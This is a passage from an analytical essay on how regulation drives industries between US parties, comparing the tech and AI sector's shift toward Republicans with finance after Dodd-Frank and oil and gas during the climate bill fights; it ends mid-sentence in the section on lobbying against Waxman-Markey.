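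Rules on frontier AI are still mostly quiet politics. Few voters have a view on what an auditor should check or how many arithmetic operations should bring a model under the law, so developers have a good chance of shaping those details whichever party is in charge. A serious accident could change that. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) studies how corporate scandals can build support for regulating large technology firms. *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026) explains Culpepper and Lee's argument that scandals can also bring together people whom party politics otherwise divides.

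### What Biden-era policy threatened

For hostile regulation to move an industry from one party to the other, four things have to be true:

1. The industry sees a threat to its business model.
2. It blames one party for the threat.
3. The other party can credibly offer relief.
4. The gain from switching exceeds the access lost.

Tech leaders who moved to the right usually cite some combination of five measures.

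| Measure | Began | Most exposed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against crypto companies | 2021 | Exchanges and issuers of tokens | Trump's regulators dropped the case against Coinbase in February 2025 |
| Tougher antitrust and merger policy | 2021 | Large platforms, and start-ups hoping to sell to them | Leadership changed in 2025, but major cases continued |
| Proposed minimum tax on unrealized gains | 2022 | People worth more than $100 million | Congress never passed it |
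| Executive order on AI | October 2023 | Developers of the largest models | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Developers spending over $100 million to train a model | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was a real threat to the crypto industry. Its chair, Gary Gensler, considered most crypto tokens to be securities, which would have made much of the industry's ordinary business illegal without registration. In June 2023 the agency sued Coinbase, the largest American exchange. City Journal's *Tech for Trump* says the SEC refused to write rules for crypto and instead sent companies Wells notices, which are formal warnings that its staff plan to recommend charges. The article comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, whose board included a former Trump official, so it shows what the tech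 right believed but is not a neutral account of the SEC. Krugman, who shares Gensler's doubts about crypto, thinks the administration was only subjecting tech to the oversight that other industries accept. They could both be right, because ordinary oversight can still put a company out of business if its business depends on avoiding that oversight.

Antitrust policy threatened different companies in different ways. Venture capital funds invest in many start-ups and make their money when a few of them go public or sell to a larger company. The Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan opposed acquisitions more aggressively, and in 2023 the number of these exits was the lowest in a decade, according to City Journal. In the article's account, rising interest rates also contributed by making investors less willing to buy risky shares, and the two effects are not separated. Start-ups, however,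 might gain from lawsuits that weaken Google or Amazon, their largest competitors.

The proposed tax would have required people worth more than $100 million to pay at least 25% of their income each year, including gains on assets they had not sold. A founder whose shares doubled in value would have gained no cash to pay it. Andreessen and Horowitz called the proposal a major factor in their decision to support Trump, according to Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024). The Treasury's version, however, let people whose wealth was mostly in hard-to-sell assets exclude those assets in return for a later charge. Republicans also controlled the House from January 2023, so the tax had no prospect of passing soon.

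The measures most relevant to AI safety were the least threatening to the industry. Biden's order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. City Journal objects that only the biggest companies could afford to comply, but few start-ups were training models near that threshold. Semafor says the order came from a lot of collaboration with the industry.

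SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down, and by letting the state's attorney general sue them. Investors feared that liability would discourage developers from releasing open models, which start-ups can download and build on. This was a plausible business concern, though whether it would have come true depended on how courts read the bill.

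Some tech owners began moving to the right in 2021, when Khan and Gensler took office. This was more than two years before the AI order and three years before SB 1047, so safety rules cannot have started the move, though they may have confirmed some investors' view of the Democrats. If that was their only effect, a Democratic promise of lighter safety rules would not, by itself, bring those investors back.

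### Blame and relief

Crypto companies could easily blame the Democrats for hostile regulation because Biden had appointed SEC chair Gary Gensler. Trump courted the industry and promised it friendlier treatment, which he delivered within weeks of taking office.

Both parties threatened the large platforms, so switching parties was a poor way to escape antitrust law. Under Trump, the Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the FTC sued Facebook two months later. Trump's choice for vice president, JD Vance, had publicly admired Khan, which City Journal acknowledges as a possible source of tension. Semafor warned in July 2024 that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon could expect more obstacles under Trump. The FTC took Meta to trial in April 2025, during Trump's second term.

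SB 1047, the strictest AI safety bill of the period, divided Democrats. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill without becoming Republican companies. Musk, the largest donor to move to the Republicans, supported it in August 2024, a month after endorsing Trump. He did so even though Wiener had recently told him that "California literally made you" in response to his announcement that SpaceX would leave the state.

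### The cost of switching

A donor that switches parties gives up access to the party it leaves. Switching makes sense only if the regulatory relief the new party promises is worth more than that access, after allowing for the chance that the new party loses or breaks its word. Crypto firms had little to lose by leaving the Democrats, because Biden's regulators were already suing them. Large tech companies had more to lose. Biden's laws on semiconductors and clean energy had channeled money into the industry "from top to bottom," according to Semafor, and Microsoft and Google had helped shape his AI policy.

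Public companies also have to consider their customers, as well as staff who mostly favor Democrats. A chief executive who endorses a candidate on a podcast may lose engineers, while a partner in a venture capital firm can do the same and lose little.

This helps explain why investors switched openly while large companies continued to give to both parties. Hostile regulation led crypto companies, which met all four conditions better than anyone else in tech, to spend on elections, but even they gave more to a committee that backs candidates of both parties than to Trump's super PAC.

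### Following power

Tech leaders may have endorsed Trump simply because he was likely to win. Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz declared for him in July 2024, within days of the attempt on his life and a few weeks after Biden's disastrous debate, when Trump was the favorite. City Journal concedes that they could be accused of "betting on the strong horse," but says their agreement with him went deeper.

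Earlier evidence is stronger. *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra, 2023) described growing hostility between the industry and the Biden administration a year before the election, when the outcome was still uncertain. Musk said in May 2022 that he would vote Republican. Semafor also reported that a surprising number of mid-level executives had moved away from the Democrats over four years. Some of them had become big donors and may have wanted access, but that would have given them a reason to stay, since the Democrats held the White House for most of that time. However, Semafor's report is secondhand, based on people with access to those circles, and gives no numbers.

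The Daily Economy's pro-market article *Is Silicon Valley Shifting Right, Or Just Toward Power?* bases a version of this argument on what companies now need from government. Software firms once needed little beyond talented programmers, but AI developers need building permits and huge amounts of electricity and chips, and defense and space companies need federal contracts. The article presents Republicans as the better partner because they favor all kinds of energy. That may well explain why companies have stayed close to Trump, but it doesn't explain why some owners began to move in 2021, because the AI boom took off only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

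### Employees and culture

Many accounts emphasize disputes inside companies more than regulation. According to Fortune (2026), young employees took up progressive causes during the 2010s, and companies short of talent accommodated them. The pandemic then brought fights over lockdowns, school closures and online speech. City Journal also cites crime in San Francisco, diversity programs and the left's response to the Hamas attack of October 2023. Semafor attributes the shift more to "vibes" than to costs and benefits, arguing that men like Musk and Andreessen resented the criticism they received when they spoke out.

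In Unpopular Front's *Big Tech's Class War Politics*, John Ganz gives a left-wing version, arguing that a small group of tech owners wanted to regain control over educated professionals, who had begun to form unions and challenge management. His model is Musk's purchase of Twitter, after which Musk dismissed much of the staff. Andreessen described the same conflict from the owners' side in an interview excerpted in *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*, saying that "the kids turned on capitalism in a very fundamental way." Although their politics differ, both men seem to agree that owners felt they were losing authority over their employees.

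Ganz also quotes the political scientist Henry Farrell, who rejects the idea that progressives drove tech away by criticizing it. Farrell thinks the old alliance rested on the Democrats' faith in markets and Silicon Valley's faith that its products would make the world more liberal. When both beliefs collapsed at about the same time, people became unsure what their interests were, and new alliances formed. This explanation is a useful correction to accounts that blame one side, but it is hard to test because it fits almost any new alliance.

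Conflict with employees and hostile regulation often affected the same companies. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, told staff in September 2020 to keep politics out of work, and about 60 of them took severance pay and left. This happened before Biden won the presidency and almost three years before the SEC sued the company. If a study found that crypto executives moved to the right more than others, either cause could therefore explain the move.

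### The founders' survey

Another possibility is that tech leaders' views never changed much. The best evidence is a survey reported in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018). In February 2017, the researchers contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives drawn at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 responses (16%) and dropped 88 from people who were neither US citizens nor residents. The typical respondent was a millionaire running a company with around 100 employees. The researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public for comparison.

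About 75% of the founders had supported Clinton in 2016, and 9% had supported Trump. They were liberal on redistribution as well as on social issues. Eighty-three percent wanted higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Only 24% agreed with a statement of libertarian philosophy.

They closely resembled Republican donors on regulation. About 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. The researchers also asked people to choose among four combinations of regulation and redistribution.

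| Group | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Millionaires in the general public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

Self-interest does not fully account for these answers. When Broockman and colleagues asked founders whether Uber should be able to raise fares at busy times, 93% called it fair. Among other founders, 96% said it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays, but most Democrats and most Republicans in the public disagreed. Computer science students at Stanford were also much more likely than biology students there to favor redistribution without tight regulation (57% to 39%). The students had not yet founded companies, and although they may have been thinking of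 their future careers, that would not explain their support for taxing the rich.

These views help explain why founders experienced Biden's policies as hostile. They cannot by themselves explain the move to the right, because the same people held them in 2017 and overwhelmingly supported Clinton. Something else had to change, such as how much the Democrats wanted to regulate the industry. The survey therefore fits well with the explanation that hostile regulation triggered the move. It also suggests why the tax on unrealized gains caused an uproar among people who had no general objection to higher taxes.

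Malhotra used the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice" and "exit" to describe founders' choices. Under Obama they used voice, staying with the Democrats and pulling the party's regulatory policy to the right. By 2023 Malhotra thought voice was becoming harder, but did not think founders fit naturally among the Republicans either. Malhotra also suspected that founders had moved right on Covid, race and free speech, but said there was no survey evidence for it.

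The survey is a limited guide to AI policy. It covers founders of mostly modest companies, not the billionaires and investors who dominate political spending, and it is almost ten years old. Its questions are about taxis, labor law, drones and self-driving cars. Someone who dislikes taxi regulation might still want an outside check on models that could help make a weapon, as Musk did in 2024.

### How to tell the explanations apart

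If tech leaders moved toward the Republicans in response to hostile regulation, they should have started before the 2024 election. The companies and investors most exposed to that regulation should have moved furthest, and they should stay with the Republicans after a Democratic win. Leaders who mainly want access to government should move toward whichever party wins.

The timing supports hostile regulation as the explanation for some of the best-known individuals, since Musk and others had broken with the Democrats by 2023. But private views can change long before anyone announces them. City Journal describes an "availability cascade," in which each public endorsement of Trump made the next one easier. The rush of endorsements in July 2024 may have come when it became safe to speak up, well after people had changed their minds. It may also have made the shift look bigger than it was. Noahpinion's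 *Understanding the new Tech Right* argued that summer that news stories about the shift "exaggerate enormously," because the list of prominent converts was short.

The evidence on exposure is mixed. Crypto executives and venture capitalists moved more openly than the leaders of Microsoft or Google, as the theory predicts. But the large platforms faced the biggest antitrust cases and mostly stayed in the middle, perhaps because they expected no better treatment from Republicans. Musk also fits the theory poorly. His quarrel with Biden dates back at least to August 2021, when the White House left Tesla out of an event on electric cars, which was not a regulatory action.

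The Democratic victory of November 2026 is the clearest test so far of the two explanations, even with Trump still in office. Donors who fear Democratic policies should give Republicans more money to win back Congress, while those who want access should give more to Democrats. The friendly gestures towards Democrats so far look like attempts to gain access, but they have come mainly from large companies and their executives, who had sought access all along. Donations from crypto companies and venture capitalists in 2027 and 2028 will be more informative.

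An industry that leaves the Democrats to escape hostile regulation can return for the same reason if the Republicans become the greater threat. When the Trump administration made Anthropic suspend a model in June 2026, it interfered more directly with an AI company's business than Biden's order had.

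## Finance after the Dodd-Frank Act

Securities firms, which trade and underwrite stocks and bonds, gave mostly to Democrats in 2008, mostly to Republicans in 2012, and mostly to Democrats again in 2018. Between the 2008 and 2018 elections, a Democratic Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the broadest set of new financial rules since the 1930s, and a Republican Congress later repealed part of it. The shift in donations explains less of that repeal than one might expect.

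### The crisis and the votes of 2010

In *Political Bubbles* (2012), McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal trace the 2008 financial crisis to three connected markets. Lenders made risky mortgages to people with poor credit, then sold the loans. Banks bundled the loans into securities, and rating agencies rated many of these as safe as government debt. AIG, the country's largest insurer, and others sold credit default swaps, which pay out if a security defaults. When borrowers stopped paying, all three markets failed in turn. On September 15, Lehman Brothers declared bankruptcy and Merrill Lynch sold itself to Bank of America. The Federal Reserve announced an $85 billion rescue of AIG the next day, and two days after that the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion.

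Democrats won the presidency that November and enlarged their majorities in Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a council of regulators to watch for threats to the whole financial system. The act also let regulators wind down a large failing financial firm instead of bailing it out. It required much of the trade in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other price, to move onto exchanges and through clearinghouses. The "Volcker rule" barred banks from speculating on their own account, and banks with more than $50 billion in assets came under stricter supervision.

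The House passed the final bill by 237 to 192 on June 30, 2010, with three Republicans in favor, according to Courthouse News. FOW's *Senate passes Dodd-Frank reform* reported that Senate Democrats could not find 60 votes before the July 4 holiday. In mid-July they ended debate with exactly 60 votes and passed the bill by 60 to 39. Russ Feingold, the only Democrat to vote no, thought the bill too weak, so its passage depended on three Republican senators.

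In *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?*, Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2020) consider the Dodd-Frank reforms fairly mild but write that they angered nearly the whole financial sector, from the biggest banks to payday lenders. The exceptions were a few investors, mostly in hedge funds, who feared another collapse.

### Where the industry's money went

The standard figures on donations come from the Center for Responsive Politics (now OpenSecrets). Securities firms and their employees gave $96.6 million to Democrats and $72.2 million to Republicans in the 2008 cycle, according to a summary by Digital Podcast. By May 2012, they had given $56.4 million to Republicans and $35.1 million to Democrats for the 2012 cycle. At Goldman Sachs, 75% of donations went to Democrats in 2008 and 56% went to Republicans in 2012, according to The Daily Beast's *Wall Street Turncoats* (2012).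 Wall Street had also given $43.7 million to super PACs by June 2012, 89% of it to conservative groups.

The industry did not stay with the Republicans. Americans for Financial Reform (2017), a coalition that campaigns for stricter rules, found a modest Republican lean in the 2016 cycle. NAFCU, a trade association of credit unions, reported in *Election predictions lead financial industry to donate to House Dems* that securities donors had given $56.8 million to Democratic candidates for Congress and $33.4 million to Republican ones before the 2018 election. It attributed the tilt to polls that favored the Democrats. The figure for 2020 comes from Americans for Financial Reform's *Wall Street Money in Politics* (2021).

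| Cycle | Donations counted | To Democrats | To Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Securities industry | 57% | 43% |
| 2012, to May | Securities industry | 38% | 62% |
| 2016 | Finance, PACs and individuals | 45% | 55% |
| 2018, before the election | Securities industry, candidates for Congress | 63% | 37% |
| 2020 | Finance, insurance and real estate, presidential race | 74% | 26% |

The rows cover different donors and races, so the exact differences between them mean little. The 2008 figure was also unusual. Between 1990 and 2012, the securities industry split its political donations almost evenly, with 49% going to Democrats, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Taking Sides* (2012). Part of the swing in 2012 was therefore a return to normal. Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate that year, had co-founded a private equity firm, which gave financiers a reason besides Dodd-Frank to back him.

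The Sunlight Foundation's *Federal candidates depend on financial sector more than any other* (2012) argues that donors in finance, insurance and real estate mostly favored whichever party held power. Republicans received 42.2% of these donors' direct contributions to candidates in 2008, 44.3% in 2010 and 54.8% in 2012. Most of the increase came after Republicans won the House in November 2010, and the same donors had also favored House Republicans when the party last held the chamber.

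The timing of the data weakens this evidence a little. The foundation's comparisons generally stop at the end of June in each election year, and Obama signed the act in July 2010. If the 44.3% has the same cutoff, it shows how donors behaved while Congress was writing the law, not how they reacted to losing. But the House had passed a first version in December 2009, so donors could already have punished Democrats for it before the cutoff. The later swing back to the Democrats also fits access-seeking better than a lasting grievance.

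### How an industry regains ground after a law passes

Congress left many of the act's details to regulators. An agency that writes a rule usually publishes a draft, invites comments, meets with interested groups and then issues a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. A bank that expects to lose money under a rule benefits from each year the rule is delayed. Dodd-Frank called for 398 rules. Three years later regulators had finished only 148, according to Demos, a progressive think tank, and had not published drafts for about half of the rest.

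**Comments and meetings.** *Leveraged Interests* (Pagliari and Young, 2014) covers 20,235 letters responding to 562 public consultations that national and international regulators held between 1996 and 2012. Business groups wrote 89% of the 10,965 letters about finance, and consumer groups wrote less than 1%. Letters are only the visible part of lobbying, and counting them does not measure their influence. McCarty and his co-authors also describe private lobbying. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, lobbied against a strict Volcker rule, and they think he would probably have succeeded in weakening it if his bank had not lost $3 billion on trades in 2012.

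Only 52% of business letters about proposed financial rules came from the kind of firm the rule targeted. Another 25% came from other financial firms and 24% from companies outside finance. In telecommunications, 5% of business letters came from outside the industry. Most companies need credit, so bank rules affect many of them. Pagliari and Young argue that an industry's influence depends on whether such outsiders get involved and which side they take.

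Many companies outside finance use derivatives to protect themselves against price swings. The US Chamber of Commerce helped organize them into the Coalition for Derivatives End-Users, whose members included Ford, Boeing, IBM and Apple. The coalition wrote to every member of Congress, and the act exempted these companies from some of the new trading requirements. Banks did not get the same exemption, but the coalition also opposed measures aimed only at banks, and Congress weakened or dropped several of them. Barney Frank, the act's main author in the House, complained that banks were using their customers "in effect as hostages."

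On commodity derivatives, by contrast, farm groups joined food and energy companies in opposing the banks because they feared that speculation would make prices less stable. Congress told regulators to limit the size of traders' positions.

Banks again found outside allies when regulators wrote the Dodd-Frank rules. In 2012, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce organized companies in retail, energy and medical research to object to the Volcker rule. Small banks were even more useful allies in the fight over the 2018 bill.

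Opponents who had failed to stop a rule could still sue to overturn it. In 2011, a federal appeals court struck down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors, because the SEC had not properly assessed its economic effects. The following year, a district court threw out the limits on commodity bets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, did not finish a replacement until 2020, so the farm groups waited a decade for what they had won in Congress. Such rulings also slow other rules, because agencies spend more time preparing to defend their rules in court.

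**Budgets and appointments.** In The Monkey Cage's *The New Political Bubble* (2013), McCarty complained that Congress had not given the agencies enough money for their new duties under the Dodd-Frank Act. Senate Republicans had also refused to confirm a director for the consumer bureau. Obama appointed one during a short recess, which left the bureau's rules in legal doubt until the Senate confirmed him in July 2013. The bureau was better protected from budget cuts than most agencies because the act funded it through the Federal Reserve rather than annual spending bills.

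**Pressure from Congress.** Republicans controlled the House from 2011. The Senate blocked most of their bills to weaken the act, but they could still pressure regulators. By 2014, regulators had lowered the capital standards they first proposed for community banks and required fewer derivatives traders to register, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Meet the banking caucus, Wall Street's secret weapon in Washington*. The article credits the industry's allies on the House Financial Services Committee. But regulators often soften draft rules after reading comments, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

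**Narrow amendments.** The banking industry's clearest success in Congress before 2018 was the repeal of most of the "swaps push-out," a Dodd-Frank provision that required banks to move some derivatives trading into separate companies without federal deposit insurance. Congress included the repeal in a large spending bill needed to keep the government open in December 2014. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, telephoned representatives himself to ask for their votes. Obama signed the bill, although he would probably have vetoed the repeal on its own.

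*After Dodd-Frank* (Ziegler and Woolley, 2016) examined the rules on derivatives trading and on risks to the whole financial system, and found that small advocacy groups did much better against the financial industry than existing theories predicted. These groups kept the goals of reform in public view, hired or recruited experts, and joined others who wanted a safer financial system in what the paper calls a "stability alliance." The alliance kept the industry from dominating the rules as much as it had after earlier reforms.

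That is a modest standard of success, and two areas of rule-writing cannot represent all 398 rules. But the evidence does show that expertise matters after a law passes, because a group that can explain exactly how a loophole works is more useful to a regulator than one that can only organize large protests.

### The rollback of 2018

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency from January 2017. That June, the House passed the Financial CHOICE Act, which would have undone much of Dodd-Frank. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Half a Loaf* (2018) that the bill never had much chance in the Senate because so many of its provisions lacked bipartisan support.

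Mike Crapo, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, instead negotiated a narrower bill, S. 2155, with moderate Democrats. ProPublica's *S.2155* lists 13 Republican cosponsors, 12 Democrats and one independent. The bill's best-known change raised the threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. It also freed many small lenders from mortgage and reporting requirements.

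The Senate passed the bill by 67 to 31 in March 2018. Sixteen Democrats and Angus King, an independent who sits with them, voted for it, according to the letter carriers' union NALC. Republicans held 51 seats, so they needed only nine of these votes to overcome a filibuster. The House passed it in May by 258 to 159. ProPublica's *House Vote 216* shows 33 Democrats in favor and one Republican against. Trump signed the bill two days later.

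Small lenders made the bill much easier for Democrats to support. NAFCU credited the result to years of campaigning by credit unions, and community banks had also lobbied for the bill. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who had helped write the 2010 act, said the new bill would help small lenders while "ensuring that larger banks remain subject to the rules," according to the Augusta Free Press. Several other Democratic supporters, including Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota and Joe Donnelly of Indiana, faced re-election that autumn in states Trump had won.

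Yet raising the threshold mainly helped regional banks, which are much larger than community banks and would have had a harder time winning sympathy on their own. The Consumer Federation of America's *Congress Votes to Increase the Risk of Bank Bailouts* (2018) warned that the bill made another banking crisis more likely. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers, but also found that the lighter rules it had adopted after the 2018 law had weakened supervision.

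### Whether the change of party caused the rollback

Republican control of the government mattered. Ferguson and his co-authors describe House Republicans as almost united behind efforts to weaken Dodd-Frank. A Democratic majority probably would not have brought a bill to weaken the law to a vote, even with 17 members of its Senate caucus in favor.

It is harder to show that finance donors brought about Republican control by switching parties. Republicans won the House in 2010, probably while finance was still giving more to Democrats than to Republicans. Romney lost in 2012 despite Wall Street's support. By the time of the rollback, securities donors were shifting back to the Democrats.

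Ferguson and colleagues think political money decides who controls Congress. They find that a party's share of the money in House and Senate races closely tracks its share of the vote. They concede that donors also favor likely winners, but conclude that money has a strong effect of its own. Many other political scientists find only small effects. Even if Ferguson and colleagues are right about money in general, finance is one sector among many, and its lean towards the Republicans after 2010 was moderate.

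Their main study better explains the Democratic votes. It tracks which House Democrats who voted for Dodd-Frank in 2010 later voted to weaken it. Comparing each member with their own earlier votes rules out many explanations, such as a safe seat or a lifelong sympathy for banks. For every $100,000 that a Democrat received from finance, the odds of siding with the banks rose by 13.9%. For a member with a 20% chance of defecting, that would mean an increase to about 22%. Many of the defectors had received $200,000 to $300,000.

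The method cannot fully rule out the reverse explanation, that donors gave more to Democrats who were already changing their minds. An earlier version of the study, summarized in the Roosevelt Institute's *Fifty Shades of Green* (2017), also found that conservative members and those on the Financial Services Committee were more likely to vote with the banks. Committee membership and money are hard to separate because party leaders put junior members on the committee partly so that they could raise money from the industry. Members of the two banking committees got 29.2% of their larger donations from finance in 2012, compared with 12.5% for everyone else.

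Democrats raised more than $330 million from finance in the years after Dodd-Frank became law, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street*, which counts against the idea that the industry won by changing parties. If it had given only to Republicans, it would have had fewer allies among the Democrats whose votes it needed in 2018. Finance probably gained more from keeping donors in both parties than from swinging towards one.

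Explanations based on lobbying and donations also leave out regulators' own beliefs. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compares banking with asset management, where firms invest other people's money, and finds that the strictness of reform varied between the two industries and over time. James attributes this to regulators' ideas about what financial regulation is for and to their concern for their reputations. If James is right, a new president can change the rules by appointing new regulators, even if Congress does nothing.

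### What survived

Most of the act's structure survived the rollback. The council of regulators, the power to wind down failing firms, the central clearing of derivatives and the strictest supervision of the largest banks all remained. The Volcker rule also remained, although the 2018 law exempted most small banks and regulators later loosened it for the rest.

The Senate's 60-vote threshold was one reason. McCarty and his co-authors blame the many hurdles in American lawmaking for slow and weak responses to financial crises, but the same hurdles protect a law once it has passed. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* criticizes this effect, arguing that Congress legislates hastily after a crisis and then finds its mistakes very hard to undo. Supporters and opponents of Dodd-Frank could both accept that argument and still disagree about which parts of the law were mistakes.

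Partly because of public opinion, the provisions that applied only to the largest banks had the best protection in Congress, even though those banks had the most lobbyists. A Democrat could explain a vote to help credit unions, but opponents could have run advertisements attacking a vote to free JPMorgan Chase from supervision.

McCarty and colleagues wanted a shorter law with simple rules and little discretion for regulators, because every decision left to a regulator gives the industry something to lobby about. They preferred the 37-page Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Later history partly supports them. Congress had written the $50 billion threshold into the statute, so changing it took a new law and 60 votes, while regulators could soften many other rules without any vote. But regulators also spent years widening the exceptions in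 Glass-Steagall before Congress repealed its central provisions in 1999.

In 2013, McCarty called 2008 "a crisis wasted." That now seems too harsh, since much of the act was still in force after Republicans, who opposed it, had controlled both Congress and the presidency. In *Donald Trump, Dodd-Frank and the politics of academic critique*, Coombs (2017) urged scholars to rethink such verdicts when Trump was promising to dismantle the act. Although the act remained law, in 2025 the second Trump administration halted much of the consumer bureau's work and tried to dismiss most of its staff. Congress also cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half, using a budget bill that needed no Democratic votes.

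### When finance is a guide to other industries

Dodd-Frank followed the 2008 financial crisis, in which millions of people lost their jobs or homes. The crisis made it possible to pass a law that almost the whole industry opposed, and advocates could remind regulators of it for years afterwards. The first AI safety laws did not follow a comparable catastrophe. These laws require much less of companies than Dodd-Frank did, so the industry has less reason to fight them, but their defenders cannot point to a harm that the public remembers.

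Finance also had regulators long before 2010. The Federal Reserve already employed bank examiners and could demand confidential records, so it could begin enforcing new rules fairly quickly. Banks already knew whom to lobby. A new AI regulator would first have to hire experts, perhaps from the companies it oversees, and a small budget in its early years could weaken it more than a lawsuit would.

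The financial industry mostly agreed that it wanted a weaker law. AI companies are more divided, with Anthropic and the funders of Leading the Future funding opposite sides. Pagliari and Young found that when mortgage insurers disagreed with banks over international capital rules in the early 2000s, regulators used the insurers' data to reject the banks' claims. A developer that supports safety rules could similarly help an AI regulator rebut other companies' claims, because it would know which of its competitors' objections were true.

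## Energy companies and climate legislation

Oil and gas companies had long favored Republicans and came to favor them more, while securities firms were again giving mostly to Democrats within a decade of Dodd-Frank. Republicans received 63% of the oil and gas industry's donations in 1990 and 88% in 2018, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Finds Statistical Correlation Between Voting Records & Campaign Cash* (2020). In the same period, climate change went from an issue on which the two parties' voters barely differed to one of the widest divides between them. Industry money probably deepened that divide, but the evidence that it caused the divide is weaker than many accounts suggest.

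### From shared concern to a party divide

President Nixon, a Republican, worked with a Democratic Congress to pass many of the country's main environmental laws. The sociologist Riley Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, dates the first break between the parties to the 1980s, when the Reagan administration began calling environmental rules a burden. Still, most members of both parties in Congress voted for the law President George H. W. Bush signed in 1990, which used tradable permits to limit the pollution that causes acid rain.

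Politicians divided over the environment before voters did. Dunlap describes a modest gap between the parties' environmental votes in Congress from 1970, a noticeable one after Republicans won the House in 1994, and a "chasm" by 2008. Among the public, Democrats were only about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to support more environmental spending until the mid-1990s.

In 1997, governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh attacked the treaty and the science behind it. Democrats were wary too, and that summer the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that set no limits for developing countries. But Gallup polls show that the parties' voters moved apart on climate change over the next decade. The 2001 and 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High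 Point in U.S.*, and the others from Dunlap.

| Belief | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of warming have begun | 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 |
| | 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 |
| | 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 2001 | 52% | 72% | 20 |
| | 2008 | 42% | 73% | 31 |
| | 2026 | 28% | 90% | 62 |

Between 1997 and 2026, the share of voters who thought warming had begun rose by 36 points among Democrats and fell by 19 among Republicans. Growing Republican skepticism therefore accounts for less than half of the increase in the gap between the parties.

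Republican voters are also more divided than Republican members of Congress. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026), which reports a survey of 3,524 adults, found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change. Among Republicans under 30, the figure was 48%. Of all Republicans, 54% wanted the country to take part in international efforts.

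### The Waxman-Markey bill

Congress came closest to limiting emissions across the economy in 2009, with a bill by two Democratic representatives, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. Its main instrument was cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits for that amount and lets companies trade them. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to those that can't, and the limit falls over time. The bill aimed to cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*.

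Some large polluters helped design the House climate bill. *Enemy of My Enemy*, a study of why companies support climate rules, traces the bill to a draft by the US Climate Action Partnership, whose members included BP, Duke Energy and Caterpillar. ExxonMobil stayed outside the group and opposed climate action. Oil and gas associations generally condemned the bill after it passed the House, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *House approves controversial climate change bill by seven votes*.

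The House passed the bill 219 to 212 on June 26, 2009. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* lists 211 Democrats and 8 Republicans in favor, with 44 Democrats and 168 Republicans against. If the eight Republicans had voted no, the bill would have failed. Most of the eight came from coastal states, while the Democratic opponents came largely from farming areas and coal-reliant states in the South and Midwest, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (2009). Region still influenced how representatives voted, though much less than party did.

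Senate leaders gave up on the bill in July 2010 without a floor vote. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists the usual reasons: the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which led to the loss of the Democrats' sixtieth seat; President Obama's decision to put health care first; and the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. The sixtieth seat probably mattered less than it seems, because several Democrats from coal states were unlikely to support the bill anyway. Its sponsors needed Republican votes, and their main Republican negotiator, Lindsey Graham, withdrew in April 2010. In a campaign advertisement that autumn, Joe Manchin, a Democrat running for the Senate in West Virginia, fired a rifle at a copy of the bill and promised to "take dead aim at cap-and-trade" (S&P Global, 2024).

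### How much lobbying lowered the bill's chances

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all federal lobbying in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng. They lobbied on both sides, so the total alone does not indicate whether they helped or hurt it. Meng and Ashwin Rode, another economist, estimated the effect in a 2019 paper in four steps:

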